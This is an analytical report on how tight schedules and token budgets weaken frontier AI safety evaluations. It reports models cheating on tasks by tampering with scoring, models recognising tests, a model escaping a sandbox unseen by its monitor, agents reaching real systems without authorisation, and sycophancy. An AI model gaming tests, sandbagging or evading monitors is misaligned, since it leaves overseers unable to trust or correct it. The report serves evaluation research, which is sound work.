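A test can also overstate what a model would achieve in practice, since benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. METR observed that agents able to solve many hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. And when testers examine how a model tends to behave, pushing it harder may produce misbehaviour that ordinary use never would.

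### When the score depends on cheating

Cheating is the most serious exception, because a model that exploits a flaw in a task can appear to have solved it. How evaluators treat cheating can matter a lot, as METR's results for two OpenAI models show.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 2.7 hours | About 11.3 hours |
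| Leave them out | Not reported | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | About 3.8 hours | More than 270 hours |

The choice changes the older model's time horizon by a factor of about 1.4, which METR said would not affect its conclusions, but it changes GPT-5.6 Sol's by a factor of more than 20. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent software. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

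The way METR calculates time horizons makes this problem worse for strong models. It fits a curve to the success rate on tasks of different lengths, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Testers need tasks both shorter and longer than $h$ to estimate it precisely. METR has very few long tasks, so a few disputed attempts can change the estimate a lot. When METR excluded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95% range for $h$ was 13 to 11,400 hours.

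METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks. It based this judgment on evidence from outside its own test, namely the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

#### Reading what the model did

Deciding whether an attempt was honest requires examining its transcript, which records the model's commands, results and any visible reasoning. Transcripts are too long and numerous for people to read them all, so METR has an AI monitor search them for suspicious behaviour, and its staff read the attempts that the monitor flags.

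For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the monitor searched 385 attempts and flagged 27. Staff decided that 14 of these were real cheating and scored them as failures. Those 14 were about 4% of the attempts, but rescoring them cut the estimated time horizon by more than an hour and lowered the top of its 95% range from ten hours to six.

The monitor had caught 95% of known cheating by other models, so it probably missed few similar cases. But a new model may cheat in ways the known examples don't cover. The monitor's flags also need review, since nearly half were false alarms.

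Cheating may be concentrated in a few tasks. OpenAI's system card reports that o3 cheated in about 1% of all its attempts. But when METR asked o3 to speed up a piece of code for a graphics processor, it tampered with the scoring in five of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timer so that the code seemed to finish almost instantly. A quick check of randomly chosen transcripts could easily miss cheating that is concentrated this way.

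Transcripts can also help testers judge whether a model is deliberately doing badly. METR said in its *Progress Report* (2025) that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had helped it decide that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing this. The evidence for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was thinner. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, and its monitor flagged seven that turned out to be false alarms. The same type of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples.

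METR believes the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. With more time, testers could reword the instructions, close the loopholes and see whether the model still succeeds.

### Scores and computing budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model can process during a task. The limit keeps tests affordable but can stop a model before it has finished. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes a study with Irregular, a security company, that gave models 10 to 50 times the usual limit on hacking tasks. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks went unsolved until the limit was raised from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

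UK AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

$$S(C) \approx S(C_0) + b\,\log_2\frac{C}{C_0}$$

Here $S(C)$ is the success rate with a budget of $C$ tokens, $C_0$ is a smaller starting budget and $b$ is the gain per doubling. UK AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take a budget of 1.25 billion tokens. A test with a small budget can therefore miss much of what a model can do, but each further improvement takes many more tokens than the last.

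The effect on time horizons is larger still. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures a model's time horizon as the length of hacking task it completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, this rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. No model given fewer than 30 million tokens finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

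Newer models gained more from larger token budgets than older ones did. Among models from the past year, the estimated trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If testers keep the same budget from one release to the next, they may underestimate each new model by more than the last.

#### Where the extra budget helped

Results were mixed in subjects other than hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in these subjects. They raised the token budget above the usual level, let models answer more than once, and compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that shared the same total budget. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged across the models.

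| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers | Gain from ten short attempts instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
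| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The second column explains some of the differences in the third. The coding benchmarks started from large budgets, so their scores had less room to rise. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on the same two coding benchmarks, but it starts from 1 million tokens. The HealthBench figures aren't fully comparable with each other, because the last two columns count the answers that reached a set quality mark, while the budget comparison uses the average score. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

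These gains may also overstate what a user would get. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one, so a larger budget could never lower the score. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

In half of the attempts, the software also gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Feedback is realistic in a hacking test because a hacker can often see whether an attack has worked. It is less realistic for expert questions because the person asking usually has no answer key.

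#### When the curve flattens

Testers can judge whether they stopped too early by looking at the end of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score $y$ at the full budget with the score at half of it:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{full budget}) - y(\text{half budget})}{\log_{10} 2}$$

$g$ is the number of points the model would gain from ten times the budget if its recent rate of improvement continued. A model that scores 38% at half the budget and 40% at the full budget has a $g$ of about 6.6. McFadyen and colleagues treat a value below 1 as a plateau. By that standard, all ten models tested on UK AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, while all six models tested on HealthBench had levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

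Larger token budgets don't always improve results much. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had used at the time, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. UK AISI found continued improvement in hacking, but acknowledges that some software tasks may not show the same pattern.

If a model's performance stops improving with more tokens, that result holds only for the agent software used in the test. METR also ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and estimated a time horizon below one hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual software. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks weren't identical, but it suggests that the choice of software mattered more than tokens beyond the first 5 million. Testers who had tried only Codex might have seen performance level off and wrongly concluded that they had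 found the model's limit.

Some testers keep a low limit on purpose. UK AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running comparison of hacking ability, and says this understates what models can do. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The capped figures are useful for comparing models, but a company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what the model can do with more tokens.

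### What money can speed up

The computing for safety tests costs little compared with what is at stake in a release. UK AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550. Testing newer models may cost more, but a large developer could easily pay many times that amount.

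A company can also shorten testing by paying for more computers, if the attempts don't depend on each other. Suppose a model has to write 2 million tokens per attempt at 60 tokens a second, which takes a little over nine hours. Running 500 attempts one after another would take more than six months. With enough computers, the company can run them all at once and finish in the same nine hours, but adding computers won't make any single attempt finish sooner.

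Splitting a long attempt into several short ones saves calendar time, but it works only if each is long enough to make progress. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short attempts at Humanity's Last Exam beat one long attempt once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, the short attempts won only once the total reached 23 million to 30 million tokens, or at least 2.3 million per attempt. Mäntylä and Itkonen found a similar limit for teams of software testers working under time pressure.

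Newer models generally benefited less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. As models get better at long tasks, running more copies may compensate less for a short evaluation window.

The evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that evaluators may have little time for final measurements. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as final on 11 November. The next day, METR learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR had some version of the model for two weeks, but only about two days between learning of the bug and sharing its findings.

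Plentiful computing power made it possible to repeat the tests that quickly. METR had also used the earlier days to prepare, and the bug didn't require changes to its software or tasks. If the bug had been in the agent software instead, someone would have had to find and fix it before the new runs could start.

Testers' time is harder to buy at short notice than computing power. Testers have to work out why a model keeps failing, adapt the software, decide which transcripts show cheating, and invent harder tasks when the old ones become too easy. New staff can share the transcripts, but they may need days to learn how the tests work. AI can do some of this work, as METR's monitors do, but METR still needed people to reject false alarms. The o1-preview result came mainly from this kind of work by testers, and a bigger computing budget would probably not have replaced it.

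### Comparing people and AI over time

METR's RE-Bench, introduced in 2024, gives human experts and AI agents the same machine learning research tasks. The scoring rewards gradual progress, so someone who works longer can usually keep improving their result. One task is to build a language model without division or exponentiation, which prevents participants from copying a standard solution. METR collected about 44 days of work by experts and tracked their scores hour by hour, according to *METR Updates & Research Directions*.

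In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast about the results, the host says that the leading models of the time scored between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts over eight hours. Running an agent several times and keeping its best result raised its ranking significantly, though not to the level of the best experts. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so the scores are too old to be good evidence about current AI.

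A human expert may spend the first hours of a test reading the code and waiting for a trial run, while an AI agent can start producing results within minutes. Their ranking after eight hours may therefore not hold after two hours or several days. Even with the same number of hours, an agent that makes several independent attempts uses its time differently from a person who learns from each mistake. Anyone who describes a model as better or worse than an expert has to give the time limit for both.

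RE-Bench measures how well people do research, not how well they find dangers in a model. Safety testers rarely have a score that rises as they get closer to a discovery. They may find nothing for days and then find a serious problem in an hour.

### The dangerous ability found after two months

Windows Central reports that, according to a person familiar with GPT-4's testing, evaluators found dangerous capabilities two months into the process. The claim comes from the April 2025 *Financial Times* report *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*.

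The evidence for this claim is thin. It comes from one unnamed person, who was speaking about two years after GPT-4's release and also accused OpenAI of "not prioritising public safety at all". Windows Central's article repeats the newspaper's claim, so it doesn't count as a second source. It also doesn't describe the capabilities or explain how the testers found them.

In April 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, testers described its evaluation under their own names in the *Financial Times*. The newspaper reported that many of them thought OpenAI had done a rigorous safety assessment, and that several had seen the model's answers become considerably safer during the testing. This supports the idea that the process was long and that OpenAI fixed problems along the way. It doesn't confirm the two-month discovery, but if the model kept changing, the testers may have found the capability late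 because an earlier version didn't have it.

Even if the claim is true, what it implies depends on why the discovery took two months. Suppose testers had the same small chance of finding the capability each day, and needed 60 days on average. One team would then have about an 11% chance of finding it within a week, and about a 37% chance within four weeks. With ten independent teams, the chance that at least one would find it within a week rises to 69%, so a company could largely make up for a short window by recruiting more testers. But if someone had to spend two months learning how the model behaved and building the right test, all ten teams would probably miss it within a week.

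## Which safety tasks lose most when time is cut?

No study has compared safety tasks under different time limits, so any ranking is an inference from how each task works and a few documented cases. Alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model would deceive people or sabotage their work, probably loses most, and automated question sets, which computers can run and score, probably lose least.

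A shorter schedule does more damage to tasks whose steps must be done in order, because extra staff can't speed them up. It does less damage when computers can do most of the work. Tasks that need rare expertise are also vulnerable, since a company can't train a virologist in a week. Some hurried results look just like careful ones, so nobody knows the work needs repeating.

| Task | Steps that must follow one another | Work computers can do | Need for scarce experts | Would a hurried result look poor? | Likely loss |
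|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | Few | Nearly all | Low | Sometimes | Small |
| Refusal tests | Few | Most | Low to moderate | Not if the requests are too narrow | Small to moderate |
| Expert red-teaming and safeguard tests | Several, if the company has to fix something | Some | High | Rarely | Moderate to large |
| Uplift trials | Nearly all | Little | High | Only if the trial is unfinished | Large |
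| Alignment assessment | Many | Some | High | Rarely | Largest |
| Checks of the test environment | Few | Much | Moderate | Almost never | Large |
| Writing and reviewing the safety report | Many | Some | High | Rarely | Moderate to large |

These ratings are rough judgements, and neighbouring ones could easily swap places. Capability elicitation belongs near uplift trials in the ratings, because testers must watch a model fail before they know how to improve its tools.

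### How much extra staff can help

A simple formula gives the calendar time a task takes:

$$T = S + \frac{W}{n}$$

Here $S$ is the time for steps that must happen in sequence, $W$ is the number of person-days of work that people can share, and $n$ is the number of people.

Suppose a set of tests takes 20 person-days of work that can be divided among people, plus three fixed days for setup and checking the results. Ten people would finish in five days, and one person would take 23. No team, however large, could finish in less than three days.

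If the company cuts the window from five days to four, the fixed steps still take three. The ten testers then have one day for testing instead of two, so a 20% cut in time halves the number of tests they complete. Running all the tests in four days would take 20 testers, and running them in three and a half days would take 40.

Almost none of the work in an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, can be split among more staff. Suppose a trial needs a week to recruit participants, four weeks for them to take part and a week for experts to grade the results. More graders might shorten the last week, but even instant grading would leave five weeks.

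The formula is optimistic because it leaves out the time new people need to become useful and the delays when people get in each other's way, which are both reasons for Brooks' law.

### The time it takes to read transcripts

Several people can split the reading, but there is often a lot of it. If a test produces 3,000 transcripts and each takes five minutes to read, the reading takes 250 hours. Ten people would each need just over three working days. A team could read a random tenth of the transcripts in 25 hours, but if three of the 3,000 showed something serious, the team would have a 27% chance of seeing at least one of them.

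Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes about 2,400 automated investigations, in which another model probed Opus 4.6 and scored its behaviour. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 200 hours. Staff instead reviewed transcripts that the scoring model had marked as worrying. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers also use AI to look for problems during training, and that people review only part of what it flags.

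Reading only the transcripts that an AI flags saves a lot of time if it flags the right ones. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that we can be less and less certain that it will. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes an AISI experiment in which models tried to get out of a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

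Those figures come from the sandbox with the weakest protection. The monitor was still useful, because it caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But testers who rely on a monitor to save reading time may need to spend some of the time saved checking it.

### Automated question sets

Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 fifteen times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, for a total of 1,335 attempts. A company with enough computers can repeat those attempts overnight.

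Mistakes in these tests are also fairly easy to fix. Twelve days after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0% because a better detector had found three more cases of cheating. About a month after the release, it lowered two scores on a web research test by 0.24 percentage points for the same reason. Corrections this small would hardly change anyone's opinion of the model, though faulty questions can distort scores much more.

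The tests that fit most easily into a short schedule are becoming less useful for release decisions. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on one set of hacking tasks, and Anthropic wrote that its automated biology tests could no longer rule out the next level of danger. It relied mainly on uplift trials and expert red-teaming instead. Anthropic may therefore have needed its slowest tests most, and running the automated tests for longer would not have replaced them.

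### Refusal tests

Refusal tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and whether it refuses harmless ones. Testers can send thousands of requests automatically and use another model to judge most of the replies, so they can learn a lot in a few days.

In its three working days with Opus 4.6, UK AISI found that the model refused to help with legitimate safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. UK AISI also examined the model's stated reasons and found that it had become less suspicious of users' motives.

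When testers are short of time, they mainly lose variety in their tests. In a small pilot described in the same Anthropic document, an automated investigator gave Opus 4.6 a simulated desktop with ordinary office programs. The model helped with some kinds of misuse that were rare or absent in text conversations, and in one case it filled a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. Opus 4.5 gave similar results, so the weakness wasn't new.

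A developer that tested only conversations could have accurately reported an excellent refusal rate for both models, but that rate would have been misleading about the models as a whole. Repeating the same requests wouldn't have revealed the problem, because someone had to think of testing a spreadsheet and then build the simulated desktop.

### Expert red-teaming and safeguard tests

Red-teaming is easy to divide among experts who look for different problems. Anthropic had more than a dozen biology and biosecurity experts probe Opus 4.6, and they could all work at the same time.

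But few people can do this work. The experts found that Opus 4.6 was good at summarising research and producing ideas quickly, but that it invented citations and presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence. A tester without their training could have mistaken a confidently presented but unworkable plan for a dangerous one, or missed a dangerous plan among many bad ones, so hiring more general testers wouldn't solve the shortage.

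Safeguard tests can produce a clear result quickly. UK AISI, for example, found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work. But the company then has to fix the weakness, and the experts have to attack the new version. If testers take two days to find a problem, engineers take three to fix it and the retest takes two, one round takes a week. Extra people might shorten each step, but the retest still can't begin until the fix is ready.

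If experts find no way around a model's safeguards in the time they have, they can't tell whether the safeguards are strong or the search was too short.

### Uplift trials

In one of Anthropic's trials for Opus 4.6, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological procedures. Some could use the model, while the others had only the internet. Those with the model scored about twice as high, although the graders didn't broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

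In the other trial, experts had three days to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted critical failures, meaning mistakes that would stop a protocol from working. Anthropic had run the same trial for two earlier models, but with different time limits.

| Model that participants used | Time allowed | Average score (maximum 1) | Critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
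| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The groups ranked in order of their time limits, with four days best and two days worst, even though the three-day group had the newest model. Anthropic acknowledged that the time limits might explain some of the differences. It still described Opus 4.6 as slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 in this trial, although the missing day could easily be the reason.

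The table is weak evidence for the size of the effect, because three results would line up in this order by chance one time in six, and the models and participants differed too. But it suggests that cutting these trials short makes the model look safer, because participants with less time make more mistakes. The trials had control groups with the same time limit, which helps in judging how much the model added but not in applying Anthropic's threshold, an average of 1.8 critical failures however long participants have.

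A longer trial probably wouldn't have changed the decision about Opus 4.6. Even if the time limit explains the whole difference between the models, a fourth day would have reduced the average only to about 5.6 failures, which is still three times the threshold.

The schedule also affected which version of the model these trials tested. Because uplift trials and red-teaming take longer, Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.6 that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It ran its automated biology tests on several versions, including the final one, and used the scores to argue that the earlier snapshot was about as capable as the released model. That is a reasonable compromise, but the argument is weaker if both versions score near the maximum on tests that no longer distinguish between strong models.

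The system card doesn't report how long recruitment and grading took, so these trials can't be compared directly with the six-week example. Participants had a few days, but someone planning real harm could spend months learning to use a model.

### Alignment assessment

According to miclchen, Apollo Research has indicated that it had less than 12 days to test Claude Opus 4.6, because only 12 days passed between its first checkpoint and the release. Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often said it seemed to be in a test. Apollo decided it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment and agreed with Anthropic that its work shouldn't count as evidence for or against the model.

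Extra staff could have run the existing tests faster, but Apollo needed new ones. Testers would have had to write a more convincing scenario, see whether the model still recognised it as a test, work out what had given it away and try again, with each attempt depending on the result of the last.

In its three working days, UK AISI found no case of Opus 4.6 sabotaging safety research. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The institute could draw on earlier work. It had studied more than 30 advanced systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes methods the institute had developed for this kind of assessment.

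Besides counting mentions of testing, which gave the 2.3% figure, UK AISI showed the models two conversations and asked which was a test. Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5, 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 50% for guessing. Opus 4.6 was therefore better at recognising tests than the older models, even though it mentioned them less often. A team that had time only to count mentions might have reported that Opus 4.6 was worse at recognising them.

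Apollo's report of frequent mentions and UK AISI's report of rare ones don't necessarily conflict, because they used different scenarios and may have tested different checkpoints. UK AISI also warned that it had tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios, and that a model might misbehave very rarely or only when confident that nobody would catch it.

The problem has grown since then. 凤凰网 reported in December 2026 that, in one of UK AISI's tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts.

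A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a different measure, taken from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined activity inside the model, and a judge scored how strongly its awareness of a test was connected to a choice it made. The connection was strong enough to count in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

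A worst case shows why this matters. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, which happens in a share $a$ of runs, and misbehaves at a rate $m$ otherwise. Testers will see misbehaviour at a rate of

$$r = (1-a)\,m$$

If $a$ is 96% and $m$ is 5%, testers see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of runs. A model that never recognised tests and misbehaved 0.2% of the time would give the same result. Testers need a different experiment to separate $a$ from $m$, because more runs of the same one can't do it. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like the model in this example.

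Alignment assessment is the task most vulnerable to time cuts because its important steps must be done in sequence, few people can design the experiments, and a poorly done assessment can look like good news. Apollo avoided the last problem by declining to give a verdict, but that might be harder for a tester under contract to deliver a finding by the release date.

### Checks of the test environment

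A test environment is the set of computers, tools, instructions and scoring programs that a model works with during a test. If it has a fault, every result that depends on it may be wrong. Many checks for such faults take little time, so cutting them saves little. But they are easy to postpone because a faulty environment often produces believable results.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real computer system during a hacking test. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and had a live connection. Anthropic didn't discover the incident until August, six months after it had released the model. The incident was one of four involving Claude models, all in environments built by the same outside partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment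 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic says that haste affected its search for incidents, though it doesn't say that haste caused the faulty setup. It had about 141,000 transcripts to check and wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it used AI agents to search them. Spending five minutes on each transcript would have taken one person 11,750 hours, or about six years of full-time work. The quick search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including the ones from January. Staff noticed the missing set only while gathering material for METR.

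Anthropic then ran a much wider search, in which an automated first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Automation allowed a thorough check of more transcripts than any group of people could review, but the earlier search had left out some relevant ones.

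UK AISI reports that an accidental misconfiguration in one of its own tests made a hacking task impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Without the alert, the attempt might have looked like an ordinary failure in the scores, because a model gets a zero whether the task is impossible or the model isn't good enough to solve it.

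Testers who lack time may also ask the model they are testing for help. Anthropic reports that its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the system that was evaluating it, analyse the results and "fix issues under time pressure". A model with harmful goals could use this to make itself look safer. Anthropic also warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

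The company judged the risk to be low for Opus 4.6, partly because its tests had found no dangerous goals. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since the model had helped repair the system that ran some of those tests, though UK AISI's separate tests make the circularity less of a concern. The more ordinary danger is an accidental error in a scoring program that nobody has time to read. Hurried telecom engineers also seemed to make this kind of error more often than they left out whole functions.

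AI can help find such errors as well as cause them. Anthropic used Claude to compare several models' results on its tests of AI research ability, which revealed grading failures and wrongly formatted submissions. The company thought these had little effect on its conclusions because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best result. Taking the best of 30 protects against an occasional crash, but if the fault sometimes gave a model too much credit, it would make an inflated score more likely to be reported.

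### Writing and reviewing the safety report

Delays in every earlier step reduce the time left for the safety report, as they do for drug labels at the FDA. Reviewing the report also takes several steps. At Anthropic, specialist teams test a model and write up its capabilities, and a separate team criticises their report. The chief executive and the official responsible for the company's safety policy then decide.

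The system card for Opus 4.6 has more than 200 pages. Reading it at three minutes a page would take over ten hours, without checking any claims. Specialists can divide the chapters, but at least one person has to read enough of the card to notice contradictions between chapters.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February but didn't publish its report on the model's sabotage risk until 10 February. Outside reviewers from METR (2026) assessed the report after the model was public, including the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. A review at that stage can still improve the next report or lead a company to restrict a model, but it can't inform the original release decision.

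Outside reviewers may also have little evidence besides the report itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work for METR "relatively lightweight" and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers who work this way can find weak arguments but have no way to discover an incident that the company missed.

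#### Doubts that have no number

Reviewers also have to decide what to do when test scores look good but experienced people are uneasy. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automated tests of the update generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for it, although staff had discussed the risk before. The company launched the update because users had responded positively, and later said this was "the wrong call".

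OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. On Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the case as a premature release. OpenAI doesn't blame a lack of time in its account, and the facts fit more than one explanation. Testers had noticed a problem before the launch, but the company gave their warning too little weight. Another week of the same tests would probably have produced more good scores, whereas investigating what the testers had noticed might have led someone to write a test for sycophancy.

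A deadline makes people less likely to investigate an uneasy feeling about a model's behaviour. Scores are ready when the reviewers meet, but turning an uneasy feeling into evidence that could persuade them to delay a launch takes days of work. This is probably how such meetings go, and the GPT-4o case is consistent with it but doesn't prove it. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when they are based on people's impressions and the scores look good.

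### Do better methods matter more than more days?

Some evaluators would say that the length of a test matters less than what testers can do during it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to models, including their internal activity, because a model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them. In the worst-case example above, 1,000 runs showed about two cases of misbehaviour. If the test were more realistic and the model recognised it in 50% of runs instead of 96%, 1,000 runs would show about 25 cases. Getting 25 cases with the old test would take 12,500 runs.

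This objection is right about alignment assessment. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and then repeated some of its audits. A tester who can only send messages to the model can't do that, even with an extra month. But such methods also take time to develop, and Apollo gave up on a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 partly because developing them would take so long. Better methods reduce the time needed before a release only if testers have them ready in advance.

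The objection also applies to question sets that models already answer almost perfectly, where harder questions would help more than extra runs, and to many checks of the test environment. For example, an automatic check that a simulation can't reach the internet could run before every test. In January 2026, that check would have been more useful than a longer schedule.

Better recruitment and grading can make an uplift trial more accurate, but participants still need time to learn, make mistakes and recover from them. Even a well-designed three-day trial can't directly measure what someone could do with a model in three months. Safeguard tests lose less than uplift trials when time is cut, because skilled attackers may find a weakness in hours, but they still have to wait for the company to fix it.

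Testing just before release can't catch some dangers, even with more days and better tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught this incident, because it happened much earlier in development.

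Apollo is now trying a different arrangement: six of its staff work inside OpenAI for four months and follow models through training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced the project in November. The team will have far more time than the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra, and much deeper access. If it finds more problems, it will be hard to tell whether the extra time or the deeper access was the reason.

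## What could protect evaluation quality when release dates are tight?

The most promising remedy is to do more of the evaluation work before the final model exists. Companies can also use AI for more of the checking, and governments can set a minimum time between finishing a model and using it. Each remedy suits some tests better than others, and nobody seems to have run a comparison to show whether any of them improves evaluations.

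*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that outside evaluators such as Apollo, METR and CAISI lack both the time and the model access they need for rigorous testing. Giving them more time would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### Letting AI do the checking

A company can run automated tests on every checkpoint and have its experts review only the results that look unusual. This makes up for having less time to run tests and read results, and it mostly requires computing power, which a company can buy quickly. But someone still has to decide whether the AI grading the tests is right, and that person may also be rushed.

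*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) tested how experts use AI advice under time pressure. In the study, 28 pathology experts looked at 20 tissue images and estimated what percentage of the cells in each were tumour cells. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. In each round, they had a timer for half of the images.

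The experts relied on the AI more when they were short of time. They also tended to follow it when its figure was close to their own first estimate, even if that estimate was wrong, which is a form of confirmation bias. Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to make this bias worse, but the pressure seemed to weaken it, perhaps because hurried people follow the AI whether or not its figure matches their own.

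That would be a loss for a safety team, because the person is there to provide a separate opinion. But the experiment was small, and judging an image by eye is much quicker than reading a long transcript, so the result may not apply to transcript review.

Suppose a reviewer accepts the AI's verdict in a share $w$ of cases, chosen without regard to whether the AI is right, and decides alone in the rest. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases and the reviewer in a share $h$, their combined accuracy is

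$$wa + (1-w)h$$

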